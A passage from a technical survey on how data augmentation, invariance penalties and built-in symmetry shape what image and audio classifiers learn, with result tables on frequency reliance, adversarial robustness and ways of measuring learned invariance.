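The result is the same for every shift, however high the frequency, so such a network can be invariant to shifts and still rely on fine detail. Karantzas and colleagues warn that their argument concerns one layer and that the effect in deep networks is probably more complicated. This is consistent with the mixed mask they found for their translation-trained network.

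### Adding a penalty to augmentation

Augmentation doesn't necessarily make a network's inner layers invariant. Hernández-García and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with random changes to geometry, contrast and brightness. They compared how much a layer's activity differed between an image and its transformed copy with how much it differed between unrelated images. By this measure, the inner layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels. With the penalty on inner activity, invariance increased from layer to layer, except in the last one. Accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% for augmentation alone, and training took about 10% longer. The network without the penalty must have classified most transformed images correctly from features that varied with the transformation, so invariance of the predicted class is weak evidence of invariance inside the network.

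Botev, Bauer and De (2022), in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*, looked at the outputs instead. They used several transformed copies of each image in the same training step and averaged either the losses, the probabilities, or the scores that enter the softmax. Only averaging the losses requires a good prediction for every copy. Suppose, with two classes, that the true class's score leads by 10 on one copy and trails by 2 on the other. Averaging the scores gives a lead of 4 and a loss of 0.02, the same as if the lead had been 4 on both copies. Averaging the losses gives 1.06, because the second copy is misclassified.

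To each method they added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities p is from another set q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The sum runs over the classes and is zero only if the two sets are identical. The penalty is the average divergence over all pairs of copies, with λ = 1. The table gives test accuracy without and with the penalty.

| What training averages | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, NF-ResNet-101 | ImageNet, NFNet-F0 |
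|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one copy per image) | 74.1% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| Losses | 75.0% → 75.9% | 79.3% → 80.1% | 81.3% → 81.9% |
| Probabilities | 72.5% → 75.8% | 76.6% → 80.4% | 78.8% → 82.2% |
| Scores | 64.3% → 75.9% | 69.6% → 80.4% | 71.7% → 81.9% |

The penalty almost eliminated the differences between the methods. Botev and colleagues conclude that networks generalise better when their individual predictions are invariant, and that averaging predictions that vary is not enough. The large gains in the last two rows support this. But averaging the losses was the best of the three methods without a penalty, and the best results with the penalty were only about one percentage point higher than that. Each ImageNet figure also comes from a single training run. The penalty may help in other ways, for instance by discouraging extreme probabilities.

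In another comparison, a penalty made the network more invariant but less accurate. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested several penalties on three kinds of transformation in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022). One of the transformations removes the high frequencies of an image with a Fourier filter. They used four strengths of the filter and measured accuracy on unfiltered images, the share of images that the network classified correctly at every strength, and an invariance score. For the score, they searched for an image's nearest neighbours in the network's outputs among its own filtered versions and versions of other images from the same class. The score is the share of the image's own versions among those neighbours. These are the results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

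| Training | Accuracy on unfiltered images | Correct at every filter strength | Invariance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 88.5% | 38.3% | 44.7% |
| Augmentation | 86.3% | 76.5% | 94.1% |
| Augmentation and KL penalty | 84.6% | 75.6% | 96.7% |
| Augmentation and squared-difference penalty | 82.0% | 79.4% | 100% |

Augmentation alone achieved most of the invariance. Adding the squared-difference penalty made the invariance complete but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a further 4.3 points. The worked example suggests that this differs from the results of Botev and colleagues because moderate crops and flips mostly change details that do not help identify an object, whereas the filter removes fine detail that does help in such small pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that remain legible when blurred, the same penalty made the network completely invariant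 to the filter and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

The choice of penalty also affects invariance. For rotated digits, the invariance score was 58.3% with augmentation alone, 71.9% with an added KL penalty, and 29.1% with a penalty based on the angle between the two sets of scores. All three networks classified between 93% and 95% of the digits correctly at every tested rotation. So a network can be robust, in the sense of giving correct answers, while its outputs still vary a good deal.

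A fixed λ also has to work throughout training. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022) avoid choosing one in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*. They start from invariance of the loss, the condition Karantzas and colleagues imposed on their masks, and consider the largest change in loss that any permitted transformation can cause. That change is hard to control directly, so they minimise the ordinary loss while requiring the average loss on the worst transformed copies to stay below a limit ε.

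A multiplier γ rises while the network exceeds the limit and falls once the network meets it. Training with a given γ is equivalent to using transformed images a fraction γ/(1 + γ) of the time, so γ = 3 means three transformed images for every original. The method matched or exceeded other automatic augmentation methods on CIFAR benchmarks. However, a network can meet the limit without being invariant. With ε = 0.5, for example, its loss could be 0.1 on an original image and 0.4 on the transformed copy.

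### Comparison with built-in symmetry

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares augmentation, a penalty and built-in symmetry in a setting simple enough for exact proofs. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix W. The paper assumes a narrow middle layer, which limits the matrices the network can represent and makes the search for the best one harder to analyse. It uses squared error and a group generated by repeating one transformation g, such as a quarter turn.

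Such a network is invariant if Wx = Wgx for every x, or equivalently WG = 0, where G = I − g and I is the identity matrix. Built-in symmetry allows only matrices with WG = 0. The penalty method allows any matrix the network can represent but adds λ‖WG‖² to the loss. Augmentation averages the squared error over all powers of g. For the sign flip in the worked example, ‖WG‖² is 4w₂², the same penalty as before.

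Duan and Montúfar prove that augmentation and built-in symmetry have the same best solution if the transformations preserve lengths and training uses the complete orbit of every example. With a penalty, the best solution moves continuously towards this one as λ grows, but in general does not reach it at any finite λ. Gradient descent might get stuck at points where the slope of the loss is zero, and they found that the penalty can create more of these points than the other methods. Under all three methods, however, every such point other than the best solution is a saddle, from which the loss can still fall in some direction.

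They tested this on 1,000 MNIST images, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The network had to be invariant to quarter turns, so they left out the nines, which resemble rotated sixes. With augmentation, the part of W that violated the symmetry first grew and then shrank towards zero. With a penalty, it levelled off above zero. Augmentation, the penalty and built-in symmetry all reached similar accuracy if λ was suitable, but augmentation required four times as many training images as built-in symmetry and about four times as many weights. The penalty required the extra weights but not the extra images.

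The proofs do not extend to ordinary networks with nonlinear layers. In *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, Nordenfors and Flinth (2025) show that, under certain conditions on the architecture and the loss, layers that start out exactly equivariant stay equivariant during gradient descent on fully augmented data. But layers that start out slightly non-equivariant may become less equivariant during training.

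The loss (w² − 1)² illustrates the problem. It is symmetric, since w and −w give the same value, and its slope at w = 0 is zero, so training that starts exactly there stays there. But w = 0 is a local maximum between minima at 1 and −1, so training that starts slightly away from 0 moves to one of them. Adding (γ/2)w² with γ greater than 4 makes w = 0 the only minimum, and training then ends there.

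Nordenfors and Flinth prove a general version of this. If training combines augmentation with a strong enough penalty on the part of the weights that violates the symmetry, the weights converge to the symmetric set. They tested this with small convolutional networks on MNIST and quarter-turn rotations, using 30 runs for each of four values of γ. At γ = 1, the networks with augmentation stayed close to the symmetric set, while those without it drifted considerably. At γ = 0.0001, even the augmented networks drifted away. Drift in the weights doesn't prove that the outputs lost their invariance, because a network with asymmetric weights can still compute an invariant function. For example, f(x) = (w₂x₂)² doesn't depend on the sign of x₂, whatever w₂ is. The experiment also didn't measure whether the invariance would hold on other kinds of data.

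### Classes that augmentation harms

Average accuracy can hide large losses for individual classes. In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun reported that random resized cropping, a standard augmentation, raised average accuracy on ImageNet but reduced accuracy on some classes by as much as 20%. This augmentation selects a random part of the picture and enlarges it. It is stronger when smaller crops are allowed, and the usual setting allows crops as small as 8% of the picture.

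*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the effect to the labels. ImageNet gives each picture one label, though several may be correct, and it includes near-duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". When the researchers accepted any label that human reviewers had judged correct, the average drop for the 50 most affected classes shrank from 5% to 1%. The number of classes that lost more than 4% fell from 83 to 37, and no class lost more than 11%. Strong cropping reduced accuracy on "barn spider" from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but gave the highest accuracy under the corrected ones.

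They attribute the remaining harm to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network therefore learns to predict "car" for close-ups of wheels, and its accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. The labels conflict in the same way as in the worked example. If 60% of the wheel close-ups in the augmented data are labeled "car", the network minimizes its loss on them by giving "car" a probability of 0.6, and it then misclassifies every close-up from the class "wheel". The variance theorem does not apply here because it assumes that an image's label is still correct after the transformation.

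About 53% of the confusions involving the most affected classes were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, and 16% involved classes with nearly the same meaning. The other 10% were between unrelated classes, such as "bath towel" and "pillow".

The overlap also explains why an obvious remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues turned off random cropping for the classes it harmed. This leaves pictures of wheels uncropped, but the network still trains on crops of cars that show only a wheel and are labelled "car". Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder crops for the classes that the network had begun to assign too often, such as "car". The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50.

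| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder for 50 classes assigned too often | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

Changing the crops for selected classes recovered nearly half of the accuracy difference between strong and mild cropping on the affected classes, while lowering overall accuracy by 0.1 points. In a vision transformer, changing the crops for only ten classes raised accuracy on the affected classes from 52.3% to 55.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the classes and crop sizes using errors on the same validation images that they used to measure the improvement, so the gain on new images may be somewhat smaller.

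Kirichenko and colleagues found similar confusions with colour changes and with mixup, which blends two images and their labels. Random colour changes mostly affected pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, as one would expect if training had made the network rely less on those cues. An augmentation can also change what a network depends on in ways its designers did not intend. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work by Hermann and colleagues in which smaller crops increased a network's bias towards texture, even though cropping leaves texture unaltered. A small crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its surface, so texture becomes a more useful cue for classifying the image.

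## Training networks towards chosen frequencies and testing what changes

Networks that resist adversarial attacks often depend more on low frequencies than ordinary networks do. This dependence may make them robust, or it may be a side effect of whatever does. Researchers can test this by training a network to rely on low frequencies without adding any other defense. If the dependence causes robustness, that network should become robust too.

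### The case for low frequencies

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) started from two networks trained to resemble animal brains. One, a ResNet18, was trained to classify small greyscale photographs and to make the similarities between its responses to different images match those recorded in the visual cortex of mice. The other, a VGG19, was trained to classify images and to predict the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys.

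Li and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that would make each network give a chosen wrong answer. They then calculated the half-power frequency, below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. They also built hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another, and adjusted the cutoff frequency until the network was equally likely to choose either picture's class. A low cutoff means that a few low frequencies are enough to outweigh all the higher ones.

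| | ResNet18, ordinary | ResNet18, mouse data | VGG19, ordinary | VGG19, monkey data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smallest attack (pixel values run from 0 to 255) | 1.34 | 3.09 | 1.93 | 2.64 |
| Half-power frequency (cycles per pixel) | 0.442 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 0.306 |
| Dividing line in hybrids (share of the highest frequency) | 0.528 | 0.371 | 0.426 | 0.376 |

The mouse data fit the hypothesis well. The fit was weaker for the monkey data, where the attacks had to be 37% larger even though the half-power frequency hardly changed. Li and colleagues suspect that training on the monkey data also gave the network robust features that are not low-frequency.

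They found the same tendency in networks that other groups had made robust by adversarial training or data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, all of these had lower half-power frequencies than ordinary networks. They also trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a fixed blur in front of it, and it became about as robust as networks produced by much more elaborate methods. Too much blur reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Frequency preference explained robustness less well on ImageNet's larger photographs.

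The blur experiment comes closest to a causal test, but the blur also protects the network directly by weakening attacks before they reach the later layers. The setting Li and colleagues used reduces a wave of 8 cycles across a 32-pixel image to about 6% of its strength. An attack at that frequency must therefore be about 16 times as strong to have the same effect on the layers behind the blur, whatever those layers have learned.

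Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, showed networks striped patches of different spatial frequencies and recorded which frequency each unit responded to most. In adversarially trained networks, fewer units responded most to the highest frequencies, and the units' preferred frequencies were closer to those of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. The similarity score was 0.817 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 0.763 for an ordinary one. The difference was smaller for ResNet-18, at 0.790 against 0.771. Kong and colleagues suggested that biasing networks towards lower frequencies during training might make them more robust.

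### A correlation of 0.98

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested that suggestion in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks from earlier work, each of which had its last layer before the output aligned with human brain scans from one of seven regions along the visual pathway. Networks aligned with later regions were more robust. Aligning networks with random noise, or with scans matched to the wrong images, had not brought the same benefit.

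To measure reliance, Shao and colleagues attacked each network, kept the perturbations that changed a correct answer, and calculated what share of their energy fell into each octave of frequency. An attack has a limited budget, so it should spend it where the network is most sensitive. They compared the change in each share with the gain in robustness, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The four bands with clear correlations were these:

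| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation with the gain in robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

In critical-band experiments by Subramanian and colleagues, noise disrupted human object recognition most in the band from 28 to 56 cycles. Shao and colleagues call this band the human channel. Blurring an image removes high frequencies gradually and leaves part of the band in place, so the networks trained on blurred images in the earlier results might have become robust through the human channel rather than the lowest frequencies.

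The correlation of 0.98 comes from only ten networks, seven aligned with brain regions and three controls. The bands' shares of energy also have to add up to 100%, so a rise in one band forces a fall elsewhere, and the four correlations are therefore not independent.

### Moving the reliance directly

Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour chosen bands. They used ResNet-18 and 50 classes from ImageNet, and replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with altered copies. In an altered copy, every frequency kept its amplitude, but the frequencies outside the chosen band received random phases. If φ is the original phase of a component and r is a random one, the new phase is the angle of

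M·e^(iφ) + (1 − M)·e^(ir)

M is 1 where the phase is kept and 0 where it is randomized, with a gradual transition in between. The image keeps its energy at every frequency, but only the chosen band still shows where things are. Shao and colleagues left the test images unaltered. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starting weights and measured accuracy under seven attack strengths.

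| Frequencies that kept their phase | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 28 to 56 cycles | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies that a blur would leave (two versions) | Similar or slightly higher |
| Either below 3.5 or 28 to 56, chosen at random for each image | Lower |
| All except 28 to 56 | Lower |
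| All except those below 3.5 | Lower, by a larger amount |

The attacks confirmed that reliance had moved to the intended bands, so learning to favour the human channel made networks less robust, even though that channel had the highest correlation with robustness. General damage from scrambled training images is unlikely to explain the loss, because the networks that favoured the lowest band lost no robustness, even though their training images had almost everything above 3.5 cycles scrambled. A more plausible explanation is that photographs contain little energy at the finer frequencies, so a small perturbation can overwhelm the signal a network has learned to use there.

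The results for low frequencies support the old belief only in part. Shao and colleagues trained another set of networks, using a recipe that matched the brain-aligned ones, to compare the size of the shift towards low frequencies with the gain in robustness. One network shifted about twice as far as the brain-aligned networks but was no more robust than any of those seven. Another shifted up to four times as far but was only as robust as the network aligned with one of the later visual regions, even though that network's reliance on low frequencies had barely changed.

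Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency reliance is probably a by-product of learning brain-like representations and not the main source of robustness. They also compared how the networks and the human brain arrange 1,000 images by similarity, and found that frequency training brought the networks little or no closer to the brain, even when it imitated the frequency profile of the brain-aligned networks. They suggest that robustness depends instead on the network arranging its classes internally in compact groups that are easy to separate, and that this arrangement happens to favour certain frequencies.

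The experiment shows that relying on these bands isn't enough to make a network as robust as the brain-aligned ones, but it doesn't show whether the brain-aligned networks need that reliance to be robust. Testing this would require aligning a network with brain data while preventing its frequency reliance from shifting, then checking whether it still became robust. Shao and colleagues also point out that their method biases a whole network at once, whereas neurons in the same brain region prefer different frequencies, so biasing individual units might have a different effect.

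### Why scrambling worked better than filtering

Many earlier studies deleted the unwanted frequencies from training images instead of scrambling them. When Shao and colleagues tried this with the same bands and the same proportions of images, reliance on the human channel rose only slightly. In the condition for the lowest band, reliance increased most on frequencies outside it. None of the networks became more robust. Shao and colleagues suggest that deleting a frequency only makes it unavailable in some images, while scrambling it discourages the network from using it.

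The two-input model from the previous section shows the difference. When the correct output is x₁ + ½x₂, ordinary training gives x₂ a weight w₂ of 0.5. Suppose that we delete x₂ from a proportion p of the training examples. In those examples w₂ multiplies zero, so it has no influence on the error, and the remaining examples still favour 0.5. If we give x₂ a random sign instead, using it causes errors in the altered examples, and the best value becomes

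w₂ = (1 − p)/2

That is 0.35 when p is 30% and 0.25 when p is 50%. Scrambling reduces the model's use of x₂ in proportion to the number of altered examples, while deletion does not change it.

### Training without any high frequencies

Deleting frequencies can work if they are deleted from every training image. Modas's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), reports such an experiment with CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network. A filter kept only a square block containing the lowest quarter of the frequency components.

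A network trained only on these low-pass images lost about three percentage points of accuracy on normal ones, while a network trained on normal images reached only 27.45% on low-pass ones. The normally trained network therefore relied heavily on high frequencies, although the task could be done almost as well without them. A deletion test on that network alone would have wrongly suggested that the task requires them.

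Modas checked the network's invariance by measuring its margin, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its answer. Restricting the perturbations to a narrow set of frequencies gives a separate margin for each part of the spectrum. After low-pass training, the margins at high frequencies were large, so adding high-frequency detail rarely changed the answer. A normally trained network also developed large high-frequency margins after a few more epochs (passes through the training data) on low-pass images. The two-input model does not predict this, since deleting x₂ from every example would leave w₂ wherever it started. In a convolutional network, however, the same weights respond to many frequencies, so learning from low frequencies can also change the response to high ones.

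The invariance was easy to reverse. Modas trained another DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10, one with only low frequencies and the other with only high frequencies, and then changed the training data twice.

| Training stage | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| 30 more epochs on low-pass images only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
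| 30 more epochs on both copies | 86.10% | 59.11% |

In the middle stage, accuracy on high-pass images fell to chance for ten classes, even though the ability to classify them had not hurt performance on the low-pass task.

Large margins at high frequencies could come from the architecture rather than the images. To test this, Modas swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On handwritten digits and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely swapped too. On CIFAR-10 the effect was harder to see, because ordinary networks had fairly even margins across the spectrum. This is good evidence that the frequencies a network depends on come mainly from its training data.

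Modas found that the attacks used in adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network had most of their energy at low frequencies, but the margins grew most at high frequencies. The frequencies that a training procedure disturbs are therefore not always the ones to which the network becomes less sensitive, so there is good reason to measure its sensitivity after training.

### Augmentation aimed at frequency shortcuts

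Other researchers alter the frequencies in training images mainly to improve performance on noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation, including methods that mix the frequency content of images, as a dominant approach to this problem.

*DFM-X* (Wang, Brune and colleagues, 2023) augments training data using the frequencies that matter most to an existing network for each class. It filters some of a new network's training images, keeping only the important frequencies of a different class. A picture of a truck might keep only the frequencies that the old network used to recognise frogs, but its label is still "truck". Those frequencies then no longer indicate a single class.

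With half of the images treated this way, a ResNet18 had almost the same accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images (92.10%, compared with 92.15%) and improved from 77.49% to 81.40% on corrupted ones. Under a moderate adversarial attack, its accuracy rose from 38.43% to 45.88%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the network using a wider range of frequencies. It would be useful to compare these results with filtering by random sets of frequencies of the same size, since any severe filter might force a network to use more of the spectrum.

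AugMix, a general augmentation method that blends several randomly altered versions of an image, reached 83.47% accuracy on corrupted images, higher than DFM-X. Combining the two raised this to 84.56% but lowered accuracy on normal images to 91.99%, from 93.39% with AugMix alone.

A network can become more accurate on corrupted images and still use shortcuts. In their earlier study of shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues found that AugMix strengthened the shortcut for container ships. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) similarly reports that networks trained with AugMix, or with augmentation that changes an image's style, used more frequency shortcuts than an ordinary ResNet-18.

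The same paper proposes two augmentations. Together they reduced the use of shortcuts, but either one alone increased it. One of them disturbs only low frequencies, and the paper suggests that a network trained with it alone can learn shortcuts from the high ones. If several sets of frequencies are each enough to identify a class, making one set unreliable may just make the network rely on another.

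### Adding waves to training images

In *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024) disturb the whole spectrum instead. Their method, AFA, adds a wave of random frequency and direction to each colour channel of a training image. The strength of each wave is also random, with weak waves common and strong ones rare. The training loss averages the cross-entropy on images with ordinary augmentation and the cross-entropy on images with added waves.

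The waves also change the average activity inside the network, so AFA rescales that activity using separate normalisation statistics for the two kinds of image.

| Network and dataset | Normal images, without → with AFA | Corrupted images, without → with AFA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.15% → 94.69% | 73.67% → 88.22% |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 68.9% → 68.2% | 32.9% → 35.9% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 75.6% → 76.5% | 39.2% → 46.2% |

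Part of the gain comes from the separate statistics and the divided loss. When Vaish and colleagues added the waves to ordinary training without separate statistics or a divided loss, the ResNet18 reached 83.25% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy on normal ones fell to 92.36%. AFA also made networks more robust in Fourier heat maps, especially at middle and high frequencies. This is less surprising, because the heat maps use the same kind of wave that AFA adds during training. The results on corrupted photographs are better evidence, since fog, blur and compression do not look like single waves.

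Simply encouraging low frequencies has produced much smaller gains. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained to favour low-frequency activity gained 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and lost 0.6 on normal ones. Shao and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit against adversarial attacks.

### Weak components and fine ones

In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between weak frequency components and those that carry fine detail matters. They trained networks on images that became clearer over time, imitating human vision from birth to the age of 25. Early images were blurred, had little colour, and lacked every Fourier component whose strength fell below a threshold, which imitated a baby's poor sensitivity to contrast. The threshold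 removes faint patterns at any frequency, while blur removes fine detail however strong it is.

Lu and colleagues trained a separate network for each combination of the three limits and tested each one on the hybrid images of Geirhos and colleagues, in which shape and texture conflict.

| Limits during training | Share of decisions that followed shape |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Blur | 0.41 |
| Blur and colour | 0.44 |
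| Contrast | 0.73 |
| Blur, colour and contrast | 0.85 |

Blur alone, the focus of most earlier work, made little difference. Contrast also contributed most to robustness. With all three limits, accuracy under a strong adversarial attack was 39%, compared with 11% after ordinary training. These figures do not completely separate the effects of strength and frequency, because the fine components of a photograph are usually weak, so the contrast threshold removes many of them. Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run.

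When Lu and colleagues used the same levels of blur, colour and contrast in random order, the network relied on shape less often. Ordinary augmentation presents its altered images in random order throughout training, so it may miss some of the benefit of ordering them.

Because a high shape share can be misleading, Lu and colleagues added a test with simple shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.71% of the shapes. One trained on images with altered textures identified only 14.32%, despite its high shape share. The most shape-oriented of Lu and colleagues' networks identified 36.21%.

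### Designing for a change of speed in music

In sound, the right frequency axis can turn a complicated transformation into a simple shift. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a detector of AI-generated music. Many generators leave faint peaks at fixed frequencies, which depend on the generator's architecture and not on the song. Existing detectors find these peaks almost perfectly in unaltered tracks, but fail when the playing speed changes.

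Playing a track 1.25 times as fast multiplies all its frequencies by 1.25. Peaks at 8 and 11.2 kilohertz move to 10 and 14, so the gap between them widens from 3.2 to 4 kilohertz. On a logarithmic axis, multiplication becomes addition:

log(1.25f) = log f + log 1.25

Every peak moves by the same distance, and the pattern keeps its form. The detector averages the spectrum over time, places it on a logarithmic axis, and removes the smooth background to leave the peaks. It then slides one learned filter w along the result x and keeps the best match:

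score = b + max over k of Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ₊ₖ

where b is a learned constant. The maximum is the same wherever the pattern lies, so the detector depends on the ratios between the peaks and not on their absolute frequencies. The position of the best match also reveals how much someone changed the speed.

Dugelay and colleagues compared this with an earlier detector that uses an ordinary frequency axis. They trained both on 5,000 tracks from the generator Suno v5 and 5,000 human recordings, and changed the speed by factors from 0.7 to 1.4. The table gives the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most AI-generated tracks and rarely flags human ones.

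| Training tracks | Test tracks | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Unaltered | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Unaltered | Speed changed | 0.008 | 0.732 |
| Speed changed | Unaltered | 0.885 | 0.993 |
| Speed changed | Speed changed | 0.675 | 0.986 |

Augmentation alone helped the older detector a good deal but made it worse on unaltered tracks. The new design handled altered speeds much better, even without training on them, though its invariance was not exact. Its F1 score of 0.732 and precision of 0.993 imply that it missed about 42% of the AI-generated tracks. But a randomly chosen AI-generated track still had a 98.6% chance of scoring higher than a human one, compared with 74.5% for the older detector. The main problem was therefore that the scores had fallen below the threshold for a positive answer.

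One likely reason is that the detector examines only 5 to 16 kilohertz. At 1.4 times the normal speed, everything originally above 11.4 kilohertz leaves this range, so the filter can match only part of the pattern. Training on altered speeds largely corrected the problem.

The design covers only the transformation that Dugelay and colleagues chose. Software that changes a track's pitch but not its length also stretches the sound in time, which weakens the peaks. The detector's F1 score on such tracks was 0.279. The detector also needs training examples from each new generator, because a different architecture leaves a different pattern of peaks.

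## Measuring the invariance a network has acquired

Suppose a digit classifier recognises an upright 7 by its horizontal bar and a 7 lying on its side by its long stroke. It labels both correctly, so a test of its predictions would count it as invariant to quarter turns on this digit. But if a smudge hides the bar, the network fails on the upright 7 and still recognises the sideways one. A network that used the same features in every orientation would recognise both smudged digits or neither. Correct predictions can come from features that vary with the transformation, as in the experiment by Hernández-García and colleagues, so researchers have developed measures that use more than the predicted class.

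### Logits, probabilities and saliency maps

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, compared an image x with its transformed copy gx in three ways. The first uses the logits f(x), which are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities:

logit error = ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²

The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities p(x) and p(gx):

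distribution error = KL(p(x)‖p(gx))

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. When one logit is far above the rest, even the differences can change a lot with almost no effect on the probabilities. The table shows this for three classes.

| Logits for x | Logits for gx | Logit error | Distribution error | Probability of the first class |
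|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 15, 5, 5 | 37.5 | 0 | 0.9999 → 0.9999 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 18, 4, 2 | 42 | 0.0004 | 0.9999 → 1.0000 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.58 → 0.21 |

If the logit error is zero, the distribution error is also zero. But a large logit error can be harmless, and the predicted class can change even when the logit error is small.

The third measure compares saliency maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to the output. If m(x) is the map for the original image, one turns the map for the copy back to the original orientation and calculates the cosine similarity:

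saliency similarity = m(x)·g⁻¹m(gx) / (‖m(x)‖ ‖g⁻¹m(gx)‖)

This is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap.

Moskalev and colleagues trained small five-layer networks on 10,000 handwritten digits, again without the nines. One set of networks had to be invariant to quarter turns, and another to three horizontal shifts that wrap around the edge of the image. They trained all the networks with augmentation. They also added a penalty on the logit error for some networks and weight-tying for others, which builds in the symmetry by reusing the same weights for every transformed version of the input.

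| Transformation and training | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns, augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
| Quarter turns, augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Quarter turns, weight-tying | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifts, augmentation | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Shifts, augmentation and penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Shifts, weight-tying | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

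Networks trained with augmentation alone were nearly as accurate as those with weight-tying, and their distribution error was moderately low. But their logits varied widely, and they relied on different parts of a digit in different orientations. In the last layer before the output, rotated copies of the same digit could be far apart but still within the region for their class. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that such a network learns separate features for each orientation.

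The saliency similarity of at least 0.95 was a target rather than a result, since the penalty was increased until the similarity reached that level. The similarity of 0.17 may exaggerate how differently the network treats the four orientations. The saliency maps kept only pixels with at least 90% of the maximum importance, with slight smoothing, so a small shift in the most important spot can bring the similarity close to zero.

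### Why the penalty cost accuracy

The penalty brought the network close to weight-tying on every measure except accuracy, which fell by about six percentage points for quarter turns. Moskalev and colleagues attribute this drop to what they call spectral decay, in which the network becomes invariant to the chosen transformation partly by becoming less sensitive to every change in its input.

They analyse a linear network with the weight matrix W. If training minimises only the logit error between one image x and its copy gx, the weights after time t are

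W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀt), with ε = x − gx

The network's response to a change in the direction of ε shrinks toward zero, while its response to changes at right angles to ε stays the same. In the earlier two-input model, ε points along x₂, so the penalty shrinks w₂ and does not change w₁. The derivation therefore proves that the network's greatest sensitivity cannot grow, but it does not prove that the network loses sensitivity to unrelated changes.

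The evidence for such a general loss comes from the trained networks. Moskalev and colleagues measured the largest factor by which a network can amplify a tiny change in its input, and found it was considerably smaller with the penalty than with augmentation alone. The same happened with a penalty on the distribution error, and with one that divides the logit error by the size of the logits. All three penalties lowered accuracy.

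### Invariance on unfamiliar data

To test how well learned invariance lasts, Moskalev and colleagues changed the test data in steps from digits to small pictures of clothing. The distribution error rose rapidly for networks trained with augmentation alone, even after a slight change in the data, but stayed low for weight-tying and for the penalty. Weight-tying also preserved more of the original accuracy than augmentation did. The penalty preserved more accuracy than augmentation for shifts but not for quarter turns, so stable outputs were not always correct.

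Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, found that learned invariance partly survives such changes. They measured the activity h in the last layer before the output and calculated

sensitivity = average ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ for two versions of one image / the same average for random pairs

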